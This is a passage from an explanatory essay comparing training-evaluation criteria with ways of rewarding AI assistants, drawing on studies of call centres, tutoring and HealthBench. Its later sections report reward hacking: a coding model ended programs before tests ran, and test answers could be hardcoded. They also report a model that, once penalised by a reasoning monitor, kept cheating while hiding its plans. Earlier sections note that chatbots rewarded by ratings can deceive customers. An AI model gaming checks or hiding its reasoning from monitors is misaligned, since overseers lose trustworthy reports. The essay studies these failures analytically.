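The first ratings gave almost no sign of which chatbot was better, even though the gap in utility was 0.59 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.38 to 0.80). A company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the version that served customers much better.

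Users' first ratings correlated significantly with utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not among those who used the other one. Satisfaction can therefore indicate how useful an honest assistant is, but stop doing so once training has rewarded the assistant for satisfying users. A company that validates its ratings on one model would need to validate them again on the next.

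These results are strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward deception when customers can't check the facts. They are weaker evidence about real hindsight, because the whole study took about five minutes and the buyers learned the outcome from a message on a screen, not from living with a television.

The simulated raters also need more checking. In a separate test with ten shopping scenarios and 30 people per scenario, the AI model chose the same shop as the majority every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate as low as about 69 percent.

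### When the simulated outcome is wrong or incomplete

A rater can know accurately how a purchase turned out and still not know that a better option existed. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the \$950 model had them, although a \$770 model did too. The customer bought the more expensive one, and it met the requirement. Partial hindsight covers only the product someone bought, so the customer could not discover the missed saving. A rater with information about all three products could have caught it.

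Some consequences also arrive after the simulation ends. The researchers prove that if later benefits are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, at most a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between two options remains unseen after $N$ steps. With monthly steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, that limit is still about 25 percent after a year. This matters little for a television, whose resolution is obvious on the first evening, but a career change may look very different after five years.

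Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model give the chatbot no incentive to mislead people, because the simulated outcome does not depend on the conversation. Even without that incentive, a chatbot could learn to steer people toward choices the world model overrates. If the world model wrongly predicts that people who quit their jobs are usually happier a year later, training will favor advice to quit.

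The shop simulation mostly had to show whether a product had a feature already in the product list. To simulate the results of advice about a divorce, an AI model would have to invent several years of a stranger's family life, and the rater could not tell whether that future was likely or just well written.

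## Tests, observed performance and measured results

An organization can also judge a course by criteria that don't depend on what the trainees thought of it, such as a skill test or the number of injuries over the following year. These criteria can still mislead. A criterion is useful to the extent that it passes three tests:

1. It predicts the outcome that matters.
2. It keeps predicting that outcome after people or AI models start earning rewards for doing well on it.
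3. The organization can afford to use it as often as it needs to.

### What employers and researchers measure

Arthur and colleagues sorted 397 published effects of workplace training by the criterion each study had used. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Criterion | Effects | People | Average effect | Average delay after training | Organizations using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 15 | 936 | 0.60 | None | 78% |
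| Learning | 234 | 15,014 | 0.63 | 26 days | 32% |
| Behavior | 122 | 15,627 | 0.62 | 134 days | 9% or 19% |
| Results | 26 | 1,748 | 0.62 | 159 days | 7% |

The last column comes from a 2002 industry survey, and the paper reports in separate places the two figures for behavior. Employers mostly collect reactions, but reactions account for only 4 percent of the published effects. An effect on reactions is also hard to interpret, because someone who didn't take the course has nothing to rate.

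The averages are similar across criteria, but they come from different studies of different courses, so they don't show that the criteria are interchangeable. In the 17 studies that measured both learning and behavior, the effect fell from 0.66 on learning to 0.44 on behavior. The average trained employee was ahead of about 75 percent of untrained employees on the test, but only 67 percent on the job. In five other studies, which measured learning, behavior and results, the effect fell from 2.20 on learning to 0.63 on behavior. Arthur and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting and to obstacles at work.

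Courses also vary a great deal. For learning, the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.59 around their average of 0.63. If they follow a bell curve, the share of courses with no benefit at all is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0 - 0.63}{0.59}\right) \approx 14\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. So about one course in seven would leave its trainees no better on a test than people who never attended. The real share may be higher, because nearly all of these effects come from journal articles, and failed courses probably reach journals less often. An employer therefore can't assume that its own course works because the average course does.

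### Knowledge tests and skill demonstrations

Test scores can overstate how much training changes behavior at work. In behavior modeling training, trainers explain a set of skills, show someone using them, let trainees practice, give them feedback, and help them use the skills on the job (QIC-WD, *Behavior Modeling Training*, 2021). Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan reviewed 117 studies of this method in 2005. Aguinis and Kraiger report that the review found an effect of around 1.0 on knowledge and 0.27 on job behavior, so an employer that looked only at test scores would overestimate the change at work almost fourfold.

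Even an employer that only wants to pick the better of two courses could choose the wrong one by relying on test scores, because the course with higher scores isn't always the one that changes behavior more. According to QIC-WD, showing trainees both good and bad examples of a skill such as handling conflict makes the rules harder to learn but leads people to use the skill more at work. People also used the skills more when they set themselves goals for using them, or when their supervisors had taken the course too.

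A skill demonstration resembles the job more closely than a written test does, but across the studies of trainees it correlated only .18 with transfer. It also takes longer. If each of twenty operators needs 15 minutes on the practice machine, the instructor spends five hours watching them, whereas all twenty could take a written test at once.

### Checked answers and expert rubrics

The nearest AI counterpart to a knowledge test is a task whose answer a program can check. Checking takes very few resources, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

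A correct answer helps only if the person can get it and use it. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what care to seek. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the control group. Model users often gave the models incomplete information. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users, but higher scores on medical questions wouldn't show this improvement.

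An expert rubric is closer to a skill demonstration, in which an instructor ticks off each step of the shutdown. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test published by OpenAI, Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria for judging responses to 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries points, with negative points for undesirable content, and an AI grader decides which criteria a response meets. The score is

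$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i > 0} p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

Adding up rubric points can rank a worse response above a better one. Suppose someone reports crushing chest pain, and a rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 3 points each for five less important things, such as asking what medicines they take. A response that does only the five less important things scores 15 out of 25, or 60 percent, while one that says only "Call an ambulance now" scores 40 percent. The rubric's writers could fix this by giving more points for the ambulance advice, but only if they notice the problem.

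A rubric also contains opinions about what helps, though they are the experts' and not the recipient's. The three psychiatrists in the mental health study used the same detailed rubric and still disagreed about most responses. Rubrics are most convincing when someone has checked that people who receive high-scoring advice do better.

### A week of training in a call center

Observed job behavior is closer to the outcome than any training-room test. Employers often rely on supervisors' ratings, which are also opinions, but better records are available for some jobs. De Grip and Sauermann (2011), in *The effects of training on own and co-worker productivity*, studied a Dutch mobile phone company's call center, which kept weekly figures on how long each agent took to handle a call.

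The company wanted shorter calls, so it designed a 38-hour course. Managers picked mostly long-serving agents to attend, and a random draw decided who went first. In the final sample, 34 agents took the course in early 2009, while 40 worked as usual and had to wait until the experiment ended. Agents could not choose their callers, so they could not improve their figures by taking easy calls.

Trained agents became 10.9 percent more productive than the control group. The average call took 4.4 minutes, or about 262 seconds. Someone 10.9 percent more productive would need

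$$\frac{262}{1.109} \approx 236 \text{ seconds}$$

and would get through 20 hours' worth of calls in about 18. Adjusting for trends over time and for differences between agents moved the estimate to between 8 and 12.5 percent.

Without random assignment, the company could easily have got a different answer. Sauermann and Stenberg (2020) compared the same trained agents with 73 colleagues whom managers had left out of the experiment (*Assessing Selection Bias in Non-Experimental Estimates of the Returns to Workplace Training*).

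| Adjustment | Gain compared with the random control group | Gain compared with agents managers left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 21.8% |
| Length of service and working conditions | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Performance before the course | 11.7% | 13.2% |
| Each agent's own average | 12.5% | 13.5% |

The unadjusted comparison doubled the apparent gain because the groups already differed before the course. The agents whom managers left out had worked at the call center for an average of 16 months, compared with 53 for the trained group, and took roughly 5.8 minutes per call, compared with 4.6. When Sauermann and Stenberg adjusted for earlier performance, most of the bias disappeared. An employer that can't assign people at random can therefore still learn a lot if it has good records from before the course. But this is only one call center, and few jobs produce such a clear weekly figure.

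The measured effect of the training also changed over time. Trained agents were no faster in their first week back, perhaps because a full-time week of training had tired out people who usually worked part-time. They then sped up, but from about the eighth week their advantage was no longer statistically significant. The course may barely have paid for itself. De Grip and Sauermann calculated that, at an average gain of 9 percent, an agent had to work 8.8 weeks to repay its cost, or roughly twice as long if the company counted all the wages it paid agents during the course.

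A more encouraging explanation is that trained agents helped their untrained teammates, which would narrow the gap even if nobody forgot anything. An untrained agent's productivity rose by about 0.45 percent for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of teammates who had taken the course, though this estimate is uncertain. At that rate, even having every teammate trained would raise productivity by only 4.5 percent. In one version of the analysis, the trained agents' advantage shrank by 0.7 points a week, or 7 points over ten weeks, so help within teams probably explains only part of the decline.

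About a fifth of customers called back within a week, and the researchers found no sign that the course changed this, even though it shortened calls. In a survey, customers rated trained agents higher for knowledge and understanding, but not for solving the problem. The agents earned no bonus for speed, so they had little reason to rush customers. If the company began paying them by the call, it would need to check these results again.

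AI companies can collect similar records of what people do with an answer, such as whether a programmer keeps the suggested code or whether a customer's refund goes through. In the study of programmers using CodeLlama, the code people kept predicted the time they saved better than the code they first accepted did. Such records are inexpensive to collect once the software exists, but they don't cover most of what people ask about, such as personal advice.

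### Measuring results for the organization

Faster work can also be worth money, and some employers have measured how much. Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham (2023), in *Returns to On-the-Job Soft Skills Training*, found that a course in soft skills raised Indian garment workers' productivity by 13.5 percent. The course covered communication, time management and similar skills, and a lottery in five factories decided who took it, according to the University of Michigan's *Soft skills training boosts productivity*. VoxDev's *The skills to pay the bills* puts the cost at \$90,285 and the gains after 20 months at \$321,145, so the net return was

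$$\frac{321{,}145 - 90{,}285}{90{,}285} \approx 256\%$$

Wages rose by only about 0.5 percent, so the company kept most of the benefit. An evaluator who measures results has to decide whose results count. Similarly, an AI company could measure its own subscriptions or what its users achieve, and an assistant might improve one without the other.

*Leadership training design, delivery, and implementation* (2017), a meta-analysis of 335 samples by Lacerenza and colleagues, found average effects of 0.63 on reactions, 0.73 on learning, 0.82 on transfer and 0.72 on results. QIC-WD's *Leadership Training* (2021) translates the effect on results into a 25 percent improvement for the organization but only 8 percent for the trained leaders' subordinates.

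These effects are larger than those for training in general, and transfer does not fall below learning. Study design may be part of the reason. Many of the studies Lacerenza et al. list appear to compare the same managers before and after a course, with no control group to show how much they would have improved anyway. Arthur and colleagues excluded such studies. The list also includes one study with samples of nine people and an effect of 11.30 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for any course.

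The leadership studies give another reason not to choose courses by test scores alone. Spacing sessions out improved transfer and results but did not increase learning. Courses in business skills had the largest effects on learning and transfer, while courses in softer skills improved results more.

In *Saving Lives* (2016), a meta-analysis of team training in health care, Hughes and colleagues tested whether learning leads to results. They found effects of between 0.37 and 0.89 across Kirkpatrick's four levels. Their findings also supported a chain in which training improves learning, learning improves transfer, and transfer improves results. The same chain fitted the averages from Arthur and colleagues' studies of other industries. The chain leaves out reactions, so evaluators have a better reason to test learning than to ask whether people enjoyed the course.

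Learning can affect results through transfer and still be too weakly correlated with them to predict results for individual trainees. If learning affects results only through transfer, and both relationships are linear, the correlation between learning and results is the product of the learning-transfer and transfer-results correlations. Skill demonstrations correlate .18 with transfer, and a single study found a correlation of .48 between transfer and results. The product is about .09, so an organization that cares about results has to measure them.

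Detecting a course's effect on injuries can take more people than most organizations have. Suppose 4 percent of operators are injured in a typical year, and a course would cut this to 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a company would need to follow about 1,140 trained operators and as many untrained ones for a year.

### Studying the best and worst cases

A smaller organization could use the success case method, which Robert Brinkerhoff set out in *The Success Case Method* (2003). An evaluator sends trainees a short survey asking whether they have used the training and what resulted. The evaluator then interviews some of the people who report the most success and some who report the least, and looks for evidence that would convince a skeptic, such as production records or a colleague's account.

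In the factory, for example, interviewers might find that the operators who always cut the power have their own padlocks for the switch. Buying more padlocks may then prevent more injuries than improving the course.

The method can't show how much the course helped overall. If 200 people take a course and each has a 3 percent chance of an impressive success that year anyway, about six of them will have a good story for the interviewer even if the course was useless. The interviews with unsuccessful trainees help a little, but they don't replace a control group.

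An AI company could do much the same by contacting users who acted on an assistant's advice and, with their permission, interviewing those with the best and worst outcomes. The company might find that good advice failed because people couldn't follow it, or that a recommendation worked only for people with savings. These interviews would help the company discover what to measure next, but they would be a poor source of training rewards.

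### The LearnLM trial

For AI, the equivalent of comparing results with a control group is a randomized trial of what users achieve. The experiment with Turkish math students and METR's study of programmers were both such trials, and both contradicted what the participants believed. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team at Google and the learning platform Eedi, reports a more encouraging result from a classroom trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools.

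When a student got the first question in a math unit wrong, the platform randomly assigned them a pre-written hint, an online chat with a human tutor, or an online chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. In the LearnLM chats, a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each message the model drafted before the student saw it.

| Correct answers | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM supervised by a tutor |
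|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two measures show almost no difference between LearnLM and human tutors, partly because nearly everyone succeeded. On the next topic, students who had worked with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The LearnLM team estimates a 93.6 percent probability that the advantage is real. The result is promising, but the interval includes both no advantage and a small disadvantage.

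A trial would need about 1,200 independent sessions with each kind of tutor to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 5.5 points. The width of the interval suggests that this trial had the equivalent of about 370 with each.

The trial also tested a model supervised by expert tutors, who approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's messages with at most a trivial change. They intervened most often over pace, because the model kept asking thoughtful questions after students had lost patience. An unsupervised version might have done worse. A correct answer on the next topic is a short-term test score, so the trial can't show whether the students will know more mathematics in a year.

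Students' opinions would have been a poor substitute for measuring their performance. Only 27 students answered the survey afterwards, and they rated the tutors' help 3.9 out of 5 and the hints 3.6, with widely overlapping intervals. Yet both kinds of tutoring had raised success on the second try by more than 25 points.

A large company could easily afford a trial with 1,200 sessions per version when it is deciding which model to release. But using such trials to label 100,000 pairs of responses for training, as many as Gao and colleagues labeled with their gold model, would take 240 million sessions. Training could use much noisier outcomes for each response, but the company would still have to collect them, and many would arrive after it had replaced the model.

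### When a score becomes a target

Tests predict less well once people have a reason to raise the scores. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for elementary school teachers and administrators in Chicago who had altered their students' answers on standardized tests. They searched for classes with two signs of cheating. One was a sudden jump in scores that the students did not sustain the following year. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as the same string of answers on many students' papers. Two students who guess independently on six questions with four options each will match on all six with a probability of only

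$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{4096}$$

so a long shared string in the middle of otherwise different papers is suspicious.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. When Chicago retested some classes under closer supervision in 2002, scores fell sharply in the suspected classes. Classes with apparently good teachers kept most of their gains, so the test still worked when teachers could not access the answer sheets.

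Evaluators can guard against teaching to the test by using unpredictable questions or by looking at results in later courses, as the Air Force Academy study did. Better security doesn't prevent it, because a teacher can drill students on the likely questions without tampering with answer sheets.

AI models have used versions of both tricks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that was learning to write code and was rewarded for passing a set of tests. It found a bug that let it end the program before all the tests had run, which is much like altering the answer sheet. A model teaches to the test if it is asked for a program that sorts any list but writes one that stores the right answers for the only three lists the checker will try.

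This kind of cheating is most dangerous on hard tasks. Suppose a model cheats successfully in a share $c$ of its attempts and solves the task honestly in a share $h$. If every pass earns the same reward, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of all passing attempts by the same factor. Under strong optimization pressure almost every attempt passes, and the share that cheats approaches

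$$\frac{c}{c + h}$$

With $c$ at 1 percent and $h$ at 50 percent, about 2 percent of the trained model's attempts would cheat. If the task were so hard that $h$ was only 0.1 percent, 91 percent would cheat. A developer who tested the checker on easy tasks would see very little cheating and might trust it on hard ones.

Monitoring a model for cheating helps, but training against the monitor can teach the model to evade it. Baker and colleagues used a second model to read the first one's written reasoning, which often included explicit plans to cheat. When they also penalized the first model for such reasoning, too much of this training produced a model that still cheated, but without the plans appearing in its reasoning. Hidden tests and occasional checks by people are safer, provided the developer doesn't train on them too.

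Measures of observed behavior and results can be gamed in the same way. A call center agent judged on speed could cut calls short, and a plant manager whose bonus depends on the injury count could discourage workers from reporting injuries. A randomized trial is harder to exploit if someone independent chooses the outcome measure in advance and records the results. But even the measure in the LearnLM trial would lose its value if a company trained a tutor on it, because the tutor could coach students on the first question of the next unit.

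The table below scores each criterion on the three tests. The scores are judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, and some would change with the task.

| Criterion | Nearest AI counterpart | Predicts the outcome that matters? | Survives as a target? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking, right after the course | Thumbs-up clicks, simple preference labels | Barely, unless enjoyment is the goal | No | Yes |
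| Judged usefulness | Ratings of how useful an answer will be | Slightly | Doubtful | Yes |
| Rating after the outcome | Hindsight feedback | Better, if people can see what the advice caused | Partly | Yes if simulated, less so if real |
| Knowledge test | Automatically checked answer | Well for correctness, weakly for use | Only with secure and varied tests | Yes |
| Skill demonstration | Response scored with an expert rubric | Weakly to moderately | Partly | Moderately |
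| Observed job behavior | Records of what users do with an answer | Often well | Partly, with a second measure of quality | Yes if software records it |
| Results against a control group | Randomized trial of what users achieve | Best, if it measures the right people for long enough | Better than the others, with independent records | For major decisions, not for every response |
| Success cases | Follow-up interviews with users | Explains outcomes but can't estimate the average effect | Unsuitable as a target | Yes |
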